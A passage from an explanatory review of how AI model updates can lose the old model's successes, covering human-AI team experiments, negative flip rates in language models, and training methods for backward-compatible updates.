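The comparison between the compatible and incompatible groups is the strongest evidence. Marvin was 85% accurate in both, and the groups differed in whether its errors fell in new places. The claim that an accurate update can be worse than no update has weaker support, because no group in this experiment played all 150 rounds without an update. The researchers took the "no update" line from an earlier experiment and extended it by assuming that players would have stopped improving by round 75. If players had kept improving, the line is too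 low and the incompatible update did more harm than it appears. If they had become bored and careless, the line is too high. The drop in the incompatible group's own performance doesn't depend on this line.

Bansal's dissertation describes the same experiment without giving the number of players in each group or any statistical test of the differences. If the researchers removed the lowest scorers, as they did for other versions of the game, they probably excluded some players who never recovered from the update, which would make the disruption look smaller than it was. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) cites the experiment as showing a significant decrease in performance, but the decrease can't be called statistically significant without a test.

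The experiment was also too short to show whether an incompatible update would eventually help the team. In the illustration where all the new errors fall on trusted objects, a player with 75 rounds left must relearn within about four rounds to earn more than she would have with the old Marvin. Marvin has a 52% chance of making no errors in four rounds, so she would probably have nothing to learn from. Any player with good habits would almost certainly earn less over the 75 rounds than with the old Marvin. The actual update may have been less extreme, but the problem remains. A doctor who uses a classifier for years has far more time to benefit from a better one, although she may also take longer to find its errors.

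Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* presents the experiment as a reason to optimize the performance of the human and AI together instead of the AI's accuracy alone. The game clearly shows that a team can perform worse when its AI becomes more accurate, but its steep penalty and perfect compute button make it a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere. Its immediate feedback should also make new errors easier to discover than they would be in a hospital.

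### What happens when an AI suddenly gets worse?

Few studies have tested the effect directly. As of late 2026, none appears to have repeated the three-group experiment with a realistic task. There is more evidence about people whose AI suddenly becomes less reliable, as the doctor's does for her elderly patients.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. For some of them, the share of correct advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 trials. They chose a good move 70% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 21% in the next five, and 33% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get significantly worse, so the drop came from how they used the advice.

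Only 8.3% of the players with a high enough starting score got back to at least 90% of it by the end. This figure may understate how quickly players relearned. The AI now gave mostly bad advice, so even a player who ignored it from the start might never have returned to the score she had reached with the help of good advice. Players also had only ten trials to adapt.

In another experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the researchers inserted a few wrong answers that the AI gave with high confidence, people placed smaller bets and the team earned less. People also became worse at judging which answers were right, and their judgment began to improve only about 25 questions after the errors. An incompatible update could therefore lead people to accept its new errors at first, then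 become too suspicious of answers that are still good.

### Evidence from other updates

The portrait experiment by Mohanty and colleagues compared people's results with an old, weaker model and a new, stronger one, and found no sign of harm from the new model. When the search results contained at least one correct match, people found 63% of the matches with the new model and 56% with the old one, a statistically significant difference. About 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. They also spent 17 seconds less per search on average with the new model. The researchers describe the improvement as marginal, given how much better the new model was.

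This probably understates the benefit of the new model, because people's scores counted only matches that appeared in the search results. In the researchers' own tests, the old model found 54% of the correct matches and the new one found 76%. As a rough estimate, multiplying these figures by people's scores suggests that people would find about 30% of all the matches with the old model and 48% with the new one.

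People in the experiment also had little chance to learn where the old model failed and form habits that an update could disrupt, because there were only eight searches and the model kept changing at random. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of how much a better model helps beginners than of how an update affects experienced users.

In a two-week diary study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photos each tried the old and new models on ten photos. They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both for 19. One person reported that the old model had ranked a face second while the new one left it out, so the new model had lost at least one of the old one's successes. This user noticed because the website let people switch between the two. The study recorded people's preferences but did not measure how many photos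 they identified correctly.

An update can also change how an AI explains its advice. Wang and Yin tested this by giving everyone the same recommendations and changing only the explanations. Participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would repay their loans. They noticed when the explanations changed, but the change had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI's advice. When they knew something about the subject, as they did with loans, their stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted their own ideas better or worse than the old ones. Changes that users can easily see may therefore affect their behavior less than a hidden change in where the AI errs, though no experiment has compared the two directly.

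The largest field study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), found no clear benefit from a better model and no clear disruption from changing models. It tracked 297 software developers who had been using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's AI model, before a US export control order cut off access for 19 days starting June 12, 2026. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Hua compared their work with that of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout.

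The share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), and the number accepted per week was 2.4% higher (−4.9% to +10.2%). Neither difference was statistically significant. If the sudden change of model had seriously disrupted these developers, their output should have fallen during the suspension, making the differences in Fable 5's favor large. The figures are consistent with a modest disruption, but not with a collapse like the one in the illustration.

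Such a collapse may be unlikely in programming. Developers can run tests, and colleagues often review their code, so they don't have to rely entirely on remembering where a model fails. The number of accepted changes also doesn't measure how long developers spent checking the code or how difficult the work was. Hua did not examine whether either model failed on tasks that developers had learned to trust the other with. To test the doctor's problem in practice, a study would need to record which kinds of cases people leave to the old model, then compare their decisions on those cases before and after an update.

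## How often do new models fail where old ones succeeded?

An update that made Marvin more accurate cut the player's earnings from 320 cents to 20 when all of his new errors fell on objects where the player trusted him. To tell whether real updates could do similar harm, developers need to know how often the new model fails where the old one succeeded. Accuracy figures don't show this, because a rise from 80% to 85% could mean that the new model fixed 5 failures in every 100 inputs and added none, or that it fixed 20 and added 15.

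### Two ways to count lost successes

Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score, *C*, is the share of the inputs the old model got right that the new model also gets right. Engineers more often count negative flips, the inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) use the negative flip rate, which is the share of all inputs that are negative flips.

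The two measures are closely related. If the old model's accuracy is *a*₁, the new model fails on a share 1 − *C* of those successes, so

negative flip rate = *a*₁(1 − *C*)

Every negative flip is also an error by the new model. If the new model's accuracy is *a*₂, the flip rate therefore can't exceed 1 − *a*₂, which sets a lower limit on the score:

*C* ≥ (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) / *a*₁

If the two models' errors are independent, the new model is as accurate on the old model's successes as on everything else, so *C* = *a*₂. The table shows three ways accuracy could rise from 80% to 85% on 100 inputs.

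| | Both right | Only old model right | Only new model right | Both wrong | *C* | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new failures | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Independent errors | 68 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 12% |
| Every error is new | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0.81 | 15% |

The update that ruined the player's earnings scored 0.81, which is the lowest possible score for these accuracies, though it may sound respectable. The score is even less informative when the new model is very accurate. At 99% accuracy, it would be at least 0.9875, even if every remaining error were new.

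*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) therefore also recommends reporting the share of the new model's errors that the old model made too. In the table, that share is 100%, 20% and 0%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports the complement, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips.

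### Three early tests

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. The tasks were to predict whether a convict would commit another crime (recidivism), whether a borrower would fail to repay, and whether a patient would die in the hospital. For each task, they trained an old classifier on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used both logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features, and a small neural network.

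| Prediction | *C*, logistic regression | *C*, neural network | ROC area, logistic regression | ROC area, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 0.72 | 0.53 | rose from 0.68 to 0.72 | rose from 0.59 to 0.73 |
| Failure to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 | rose from 0.72 to 0.77 | rose from 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Death in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 | rose from 0.68 to 0.77 | rose from 0.71 to 0.84 |

At worst, the new classifier failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. The performance figures, however, are areas under the ROC curve, not accuracies. This area is the chance that a classifier assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. Accuracy also depends on the threshold chosen to turn risks into yes-or-no answers. A new classifier can therefore rank patients better and still be less accurate at that threshold, for example because it overstates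 everyone's risk.

Unless the researchers balanced the data, the score of 0.40 probably reflects a fall in accuracy as well as a change in which patients the classifier got wrong. If *C* is 0.40, the new classifier's accuracy at the threshold is at most 1 − 0.6*a*₁, where *a*₁ is the old classifier's accuracy. If the old classifier was 70% accurate, the new one was at most 58% accurate. The new one could match the old one only if the old one was no more than 62.5% accurate. Most hospital patients survive, so a classifier that predicted survival for everybody would normally do better than that.

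The old classifiers were also trained on only 200 examples, far fewer than most developers would use for a product. The tests show that better ranking does not guarantee compatibility, but the scores are a poor guide to how much compatibility a typical update loses.

### Why do errors move?

Retraining a model can change which errors it makes, even if the data stay the same. Training a neural network usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs produce different models. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their starting numbers. Both got 78.3% of the test images right, but they differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative flips, the flip rate was 5.2% and the compatibility score about 0.93.

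When the researchers trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice, the two copies had a flip rate of 6.4%. That is about 30% of the rate that independent errors would produce, so the copies made many of the same errors.

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found similar instability in BERT, an early language model that they trained to classify text. Changing only the random seed, which controls the random choices in training, produced flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks. On one task, replacing BERT with a larger version raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points but caused negative flips on 2.8% of inputs.

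Simpler models can also fail where their predecessors succeeded. When Srivastava and colleagues trained logistic regression twice on the same 6,000 credit records, the second classifier was correct on 94.5% of the cases the first had classified correctly. The classifiers had low confidence on most of the remaining cases, but not all. A user who relies on the old classifier when it is confident would have no warning about the exceptions.

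Switching to a new architecture also changes which inputs a model gets wrong, though it doesn't always cause more flips than retraining the old one. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the flip rate was 4.9%, lower than the 6.4% from training ResNet-18 twice. ResNet-50 made fewer errors overall, which left less room for new ones. The flip rate rose to 8.1% when they retrained a classifier to recognize 1,000 kinds of object instead of 500. They measured this only on images of the original 500 kinds, but the new classifier had twice as many labels to choose from.

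An update's new errors can be more concentrated if some of the new training labels are wrong. Srivastava and colleagues simulated an update to software that reads printed characters. The new version had five times as much training data, but a quarter of the labels for some similar characters, such as the digit 0 and the letter o, were swapped. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, and the compatibility score was 0.89. But accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit 0, and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, even though none of the swapped labels involved Z. A company that used the software to catch receipts from a fake "G00gle" would miss almost all of them after the update.

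Language models can also lose the ability to solve a problem because of reinforcement learning, which developers often use to train them. The model attempts a problem several times, and an automatic check rewards the right answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) examines the common version, in which the model learns from a problem only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Once the model solves a problem every time, that problem stops contributing to training, and later changes to the model can undo the solution.

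To test this, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from such training and used them to train fresh copies of the original model, one on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. They compared each copy's final success rate on every problem with its best rate during training. For a small model from Meta's Llama family learning to program, the average drop was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, although the copies trained that way also reached higher peaks.

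*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models got up to 25% of a benchmark's questions right at some point in training but wrong at the end. Some of this is probably luck. If a model's chance of solving a problem stayed at one in five throughout training, it would have an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight tests, and still an 80% chance of failing the final test.

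### How many successes do language models lose?

For many tasks, researchers can still mark a language model's answers right or wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, matched multiple-choice answers to the key, compared final answers in mathematics, and ran programs against tests. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each update raised average accuracy across the three kinds of task by 4 to 20 points. The table shows the fraction of the old model's successes that the new model lost, which is 1 − *C*. Sheng and Lu call this the negative flip rate, but it is larger than the rate defined above because its denominator leaves out the questions the old model got wrong.

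| Test | Task | Old successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3–24% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 10–14% |

The highest figure comes from an update to Mistral that slightly improved its accuracy on MATH. The new version failed on 248 of the only 449 problems the old one had solved, so a user who had found those problems would have lost more than half of them. A developer looking at the whole test could easily have missed this, because 248 is about 5% of its 5,000 problems.

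On multiple-choice questions, the correct answers that the new models lost tended to be ones the old model had been unsure of. This pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, where the old model's confidence was often little better than chance at predicting which successes would disappear. The programming results are rough because the old models solved only 43 to 125 of the HumanEval problems. All the models were small and answered without an explicit reasoning phase, so the figures may not apply to today's strongest systems. A new model that is 98% accurate on a test can have a negative flip rate of at most 2%.

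Summaries and other free text have no single right answer, so *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compares each model's output with a reference text using a similarity score, such as one that counts shared words. It counts a negative flip whenever the new output scores lower than the old one. A trivial drop counts as much as a disastrous one, so the paper also reports the average size of the drops. A summary that makes the same points in different words may score lower without being any worse.

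Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where the new model replaces one wrong answer with another. This leaves accuracy unchanged, but a user may have learned to recognize the old mistake and work around it.

### When a prompt stops working

People often spend a long time finding prompts that work well with a particular model. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested whether such prompts still work after an update. The models graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it exactly matched a human's. They kept two prompts fixed while changing the model. One asked for a grade directly, and the other had the model first check the passage against a list of questions.

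| Update | Negative flips, direct prompt | Negative flips, question list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The paper describes these percentages as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini got right with the direct prompt. Accuracy with that prompt fell from 56% to 36% on one set of queries and from 60% to 39% on the other. With the question list, accuracy rose on both sets. The update therefore made one established prompt much less effective without making the model worse at the task in general.

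Smaller updates usually changed less. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, both released in 2026, the direct prompt had a flip rate of only 2.3%. Exact agreement is a strict standard, since a move from a grade of 2 to a 3 may reflect only a slight change in the model's assessment. In the Gemini family, 4.6% of the lost successes with the direct prompt came from answers in the wrong format rather than errors of judgment.

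A model can also keep its knowledge but respond differently to a prompt. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that after extra training on code, a model might answer a question about US presidents and then add a piece of computer code. Including a few examples in the prompt reduced the problem. If a test marks such an answer wrong, the failure is real for someone who keeps using the old prompt, but the model may still have the knowledge.

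### How much of the change is chance?

A new model can fail where the old one succeeded just because the old one guessed correctly. Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and guesses at random on the other 40. It will get about 70 right. If a new version reliably answers the same 60 and guesses again on the rest, it will miss about 7.5 of the ten questions the old version guessed correctly. The negative flip rate is then about 7.5%, even though both versions are equally reliable on every question.

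Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of such flips from their results. In about 30 comparisons of models before and after further training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and factual knowledge. But their correction assumes that the new model is as likely to fail on questions the old model guessed correctly as on any others. In the example, the correction would subtract 3 points instead of 7.5. Where both versions guess on the same questions, the corrected figures are still too high.

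Language models also vary from one attempt to the next. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two attempts will produce a negative flip a quarter of the time, even without an update. Yu and colleagues checked for this by running each Gemini Flash model three times and found that its overall accuracy barely changed. Individual grades could still have changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Random variation can't plausibly explain a flip rate of 28%, but it could account for part of the 2.3%.

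Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured the variation directly by asking each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Cacioli tested two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, and counted a question as changed if the difference between versions was larger than the estimated measurement error. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with accuracy improving on 15.3% of questions and declining on 12.7%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with accuracy declining on either 10.3% or 13.5% of questions (the paper's counts are inconsistent).

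These figures include some noise, since a difference of two right answers in ten was enough to count as a change. For a question with a 50% chance of success, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time. But 71% of the changed questions for Llama and 84% for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten, which would happen by chance only about 12% of the time for a question with the same 50% chance of success.

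Cacioli also reports that Qwen's declines were no more numerous than random swaps of the version labels would produce. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of each change but not its size, so the test can show only whether declines outnumbered improvements, not whether the declines were noise.

Comparing single answers, as Sheng and Lu did, can give a reasonable idea of how common flips are but still be wrong about many individual questions. When Cacioli compared one answer from each version of Llama, 329 questions appeared to have changed, but a quarter of those showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The single answers also missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed.

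Some of the losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology, but it got worse on about three physics questions for every two on which it improved. Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse in law. A physics student who had learned to trust Llama 3 would have had reason to check Llama 3.1's answers more carefully, even though its average score was higher.

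## How can an update be trained to keep the old model's successes?

Developers usually train a new model without reference to the old one. Training reduces the model's loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. A mistake on a physics question that the old model always got right adds no more to the loss than a mistake on one the old model never solved.

### Penalizing new errors

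Bansal and colleagues propose a loss in which new errors count for more. They start from log loss, which is −ln *p* if the model gives the right answer a probability of *p*. (Their paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) They then add a penalty called dissonance, multiplied by a weight λ:

total loss = *L*(*x*, *y*, *h*₂) + λ*D*(*x*, *y*, *h*₁, *h*₂)

Here *y* is the right answer for input *x*. The dissonance *D* equals the new model's log loss if the old model, *h*₁, was right about *x*, and zero if it was wrong.

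Suppose a new classifier assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer for a patient, which gives a log loss of 0.51. With a weight λ of 1, the total loss is 0.51 if the old classifier was wrong about that patient and 1.02 if it was right. This is the same as counting each patient the old classifier got right 1 + λ times.

Bansal and colleagues call this version new-error dissonance and compare it with two others. Imitation dissonance penalizes the new model for giving different probabilities from the old one. Strict imitation does the same, but only where the old model was right. The table shows the penalties for two hypothetical patients, based on the probability each classifier assigns to the right answer.

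| Old classifier | New classifier | New-error | Imitation | Strict imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (right) | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 0.55 (right) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.9 | 0 | 1.86 | 0 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both kinds of imitation reward the new classifier for being as unsure as the old one about the first patient, and ordinary imitation rewards it for repeating the old one's mistake on the second.

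New-error dissonance worked best on all three of the researchers' prediction tasks. They explain that imitating the old model makes sense only if that model is accurate and its probabilities are well calibrated, and their old model was trained on just 200 examples.

Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. When Bansal and colleagues plotted performance against compatibility for logistic regression, the curves were generally fairly flat over the first half and steeper after that. A developer could therefore gain some compatibility, but not full compatibility, with little loss of performance. With a very large λ, the new model learns almost entirely from cases the old one got right, so training does little to correct the old model's errors.

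### Compatible with the old model or with the user?

New-error dissonance protects every old success equally, but a user benefits only from the ones she relies on. For example, one player overrides Marvin on all small objects, although it fails only on small circles. If an update moves Marvin's 20 errors from small circles to small squares, it loses 20 of its 80 old successes, and its compatibility score is 0.75. The player still earns 240 cents per 100 objects because she computes the answers for both kinds herself. Giving up accuracy to prevent those new errors would not have helped her.

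In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tried to fit the penalty to each user. In their example, a doctor specializes in facial moles. An update raises a system's overall accuracy at recognizing cancerous moles from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%. Their method can give extra weight to the doctor's own past cases, to those of them that the old model got right, or to both. They compared eight such combinations with Bansal and colleagues' version, which ignores individual histories, and used cases held back from training to choose the best for each user.

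They drew a curve of accuracy against compatibility for each user and measured the area under it. On two sets of records of students answering questions, personalization increased this area by an average of 22.7% and 21.3%, which doesn't mean that users would see 20% fewer new errors. Among the 20 students listed, the median improvement was about 6%, one student's was 307%, and personalization made the results worse for six. The gains were smaller when they fitted the penalty to groups, at 12.7% for groups based on family relationship and 4.7% for groups based on race.

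In the first set of student records, personalization tended to help most when a student's history differed from everyone else's. This makes sense, since a general penalty already protects a user whose cases are typical. Personalization also requires enough history. In the second set, a model trained only on one student's 193 records did far worse than the unpersonalized model.

The study shows that protecting a user's own cases can reduce the new model's accuracy less than protecting all cases. But this doesn't quite make the update compatible with her mental model, because the method accounts for which cases she has and not for which answers she trusts. A doctor may see face moles every day and always ignore the system's advice about them. To protect the successes she relies on, a developer would need to know which recommendations she accepts. The students in the study weren't taking advice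 from the model, which predicted whether they would answer correctly. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble her past ones.

### Copying the old model where it was right

Yan and colleagues got different results with large image classifiers. Their method, focal distillation, builds on knowledge distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Focal distillation makes the new model copy the old one on every training image, but puts more weight on images the old model got right. The weight on each image is

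α + β if the old model was right, and α if it was wrong.

The researchers tried to reduce negative flips between two training runs of ResNet-18. One of their methods used the same formula as new-error dissonance. Setting α to zero gives something close to strict imitation, and setting β to zero gives something close to ordinary imitation.

| Training method | Negative flip rate | New model's error rate |
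|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| New-error dissonance | 5.72% | 29.34% |
| Copying only where the old model was right (α = 0, β = 1) | 5.25% | 31.52% |
| Copying everywhere equally (α = 1, β = 0) | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 2.35% | 30.47% |

Training the new model to copy the old one on all images worked better than copying it only on the images the old model got right, and both methods prevented more flips than new-error dissonance. Yan and colleagues say the new model needs to learn the old one's behavior from all the images. They also found it hard to choose a weight for new-error dissonance that protected the old model's successes without making the network memorize its training images.

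The old model's quality probably explains much of the difference from Bansal and colleagues' results. Here the old model was as accurate as the new one, so copying it did little harm. But too much emphasis on the old successes, with β at 20, raised the flip rate to 6.94% and the error rate to 33.55%.

Focal distillation helped less when the new model had more to learn. In the update from 500 to 1,000 kinds of object, it reduced the flip rate only from 8.05% to 7.07%.

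### Averaging out chance

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models, which reduces the random differences between training runs. When Yan and colleagues replaced the old and new networks with ensembles of 16, the flip rate fell to 1.70% and the error rate to about 26%. But the system then has to run 16 networks for every image.

*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) explains why averaging works. A network gives each possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest one. Copies that start from different random numbers produce scores that vary around an average. Averaging the scores of *m* copies divides this variance by *m*, so with eight copies in each ensemble, the typical chance difference between the old and new scores shrinks to 1/√8, or about 35%, of its original size. If the old and new ensembles use the same architecture, almost all the flips should disappear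 as the ensembles grow. Different architectures have different average scores, so some flips remain however many copies the developer adds.

The ELODI method gets most of this benefit without running an ensemble after release. A developer trains eight copies of the new network and averages their scores, then trains a single network to match the average. In the best version, the single network matches only the ten highest scores for each image. The developer releases only the single network. In an update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, ELODI reduced the flip rate from 4.30% to 2.11%, close to the full ensemble's 1.95%. The new model's error rate also fell, from 24.66% to 23.10%.

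To get these results, Zhao and colleagues trained the old network in the same way. If a company's existing model had ordinary training, they suggest training the new one to match both the old model's scores and the ensemble's.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes a simpler way to turn an ensemble into one model, by averaging the models' weights. It reports that this reduces negative flips as well as an ensemble does, while taking only as much computation to run as a single model.

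A more recent method deals with updates that add new categories. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, argue that new categories shrink the margin by which the old ones win, so a small change in scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. During training, they add a fixed bonus to the score of every new category. Suppose "cat" is an old category, "dog" is a new one, and the bonus is 1.5. If a picture of a cat scores 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the bonus raises "dog" to 2.5, above "cat", and the network must learn to separate the two more clearly. The bonus is removed when people use the model, which leaves the old categories with a wider lead.

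The bonus alone makes the model worse at new categories, so Ricci and colleagues also train it to copy both the old model and an ordinary new model that has learned all the categories. They give extra weight to copying each model where that model is right.

They tested this on an update from 500 to 1,000 kinds of object with ResNet-18. One version of their method reduced the flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% and barely changed the overall error rate, which was 32.76% compared with 32.88%. Their version of ELODI reduced the flip rate only to 7.61%. When the update also replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, their method again had fewer flips than ELODI, but ELODI had a slightly lower overall error rate. Even the better results from 2025 still lose many of the old model's successes. A flip rate of 6.09% is about a third of what independent errors would produce.

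### Choosing which model's answer to keep

A developer can also keep the old model running and decide, case by case, how much to use its answer. Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, add a small network called a gate, which produces a number *g* between 0 and 1 for each input:

combined score = (1 − *g*) × old score / *T* + *g* × new score

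The constant *T* rescales the old model's scores. During training, the gate learns to rely more on the old model where the new one tends to be wrong. The researchers first train the new model alone, because otherwise the gate would quickly learn to rely mostly on the old model.

Across two updates to BERT and three text classification tasks, the gate reduced negative flips by an average of 62% without reducing accuracy. On a task where the models judged whether a paragraph answered a question, changing to a larger version of BERT caused a negative flip rate of 2.72%, which the gate reduced to 0.73%. Always giving the old and new models equal weight reduced it to 1.04%, so a simple average provided most of the benefit. Averaging 20 copies of the new model reduced it only to 1.82%, probably because none of those copies had the old model's particular successes.

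The drawback is that the company must run both models. Lai and colleagues suggest storing the old model's outputs for inputs it has already seen. For a new input, the system would use the stored output for the most similar earlier input.

After an update, a system that has already labeled a large collection, such as a user's photos, can keep or replace each stored label. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use Bayes' rule to combine the answers of every model so far, weighted by how reliable each has been. Their most cautious rule changes a label only if the new label is more than a chosen number of times as probable as the stored one. If that number is 10, the system would keep a stored label of "truck" when the probabilities are 80% for "deer" and 10% for "truck", but change it to "deer" when they are 85% and 5%.

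The ratio represents the harm of a new error divided by the benefit of fixing an old one. In the assembly-line game, a new error on an object where the player trusts Marvin costs her 20 cents. Fixing an error on an object she computes herself earns her at most 4 cents, and only after she learns to accept Marvin's answer. These amounts would justify a ratio of 5.

Träuble and colleagues simulated 16 updates to the labels of 25,000 images. Always taking the newest model's answer caused 24,214 negative flips in total and reached 79.2% accuracy. With the ratio of 10, there were 2,112 flips, and final accuracy was 77.0%. The system can also use much less computation. When it rechecked only the most uncertain 10% of images at each update, it caused 515 flips and reached 75.2% accuracy. The method doesn't need the correct labels for the collection, but it needs an estimate of each model's accuracy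 from other data.

### Adapters for language models

Retraining a large language model from scratch for compatibility would be very expensive. Companies often adapt a model to a particular task by training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and they have to train a new one when the underlying model changes. MUSCLE, a method proposed by Echterhoff and colleagues, adds compatibility at this stage.

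The developer starts with an ordinary adapter for the new model and trains it further, one token at a time. Training pulls the adapted model toward the ordinary new version where it predicts the right next token, and toward the old version where it doesn't. The old version may be wrong there too, but Echterhoff and colleagues see some value in keeping familiar mistakes if the model can't produce a better answer.

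| Update | Task | Flip rate without MUSCLE | With MUSCLE | Accuracy without MUSCLE | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | Choosing how a passage continues | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | School mathematics | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | School mathematics | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

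The first row shows the paper's largest reduction in flips, about 40%. Part of that reduction comes from the rise in accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones. The flip rate was about 52% of the rate expected if the two versions' errors were independent, and MUSCLE lowered that to about 41%. By that measure, the improvement is closer to a fifth. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions.

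The method worked best when the old and new versions were about equally accurate. It also reduced flips in conversation summaries by 16% to 27%. It does not cover updates that change how the model divides text into tokens, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The models tested had at most 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the method would work on today's leading systems.

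### Objections to compatible training

Some methods for keeping the old model's successes make the AI less accurate overall, but ELODI and the best MUSCLE results show that this is not inevitable. A small loss of accuracy can also be worthwhile. Suppose a developer can update Marvin in one of two ways. The first version is 85% accurate but makes six errors per 100 objects on kinds the player trusts. The second is 83% accurate but makes only one such error. If the player keeps her habits, she earns 200 cents per 100 objects with the first version and 300 with the second. Once she has learned all the new errors, she earns 340 with the first and 332 with the second. If relearning takes 50 rounds, she must play another 625 before the more accurate version makes up the difference. Compatibility therefore matters more when updates are frequent, because users have less time to benefit from relearning.

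Copying a weak old model can also make a new one much less accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested focal distillation on photos of plants and animals, using an old network trained on only half the photos of each species. The old network was wrong 79% of the time, and an ordinary new one 36%. Focal distillation reduced the flip rate from 3.8% to 2.0%, but raised the new network's error rate to 67%. With ELODI, which doesn't copy the old model, the error rate was 34% and the flip rate 1.5%. The old mathematics model in the last row of the MUSCLE table was only 3.4% accurate, and Echterhoff and colleagues question whether copying such a model is desirable. They also warn that a new model could inherit the old one's biases, but they did not test this.

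Protection of old successes may weaken over a series of updates. If each new model preserves only its predecessor's successes, a correct answer lost in one update isn't protected in the next. Using the gate to preserve answers from every version could require running more models with each update. ELODI avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on a particular old model. In a series of three networks, it cut the flip rates between versions from about 4% to about 2%. But it requires eight extra training runs for each version, which would be too expensive for the largest language models.

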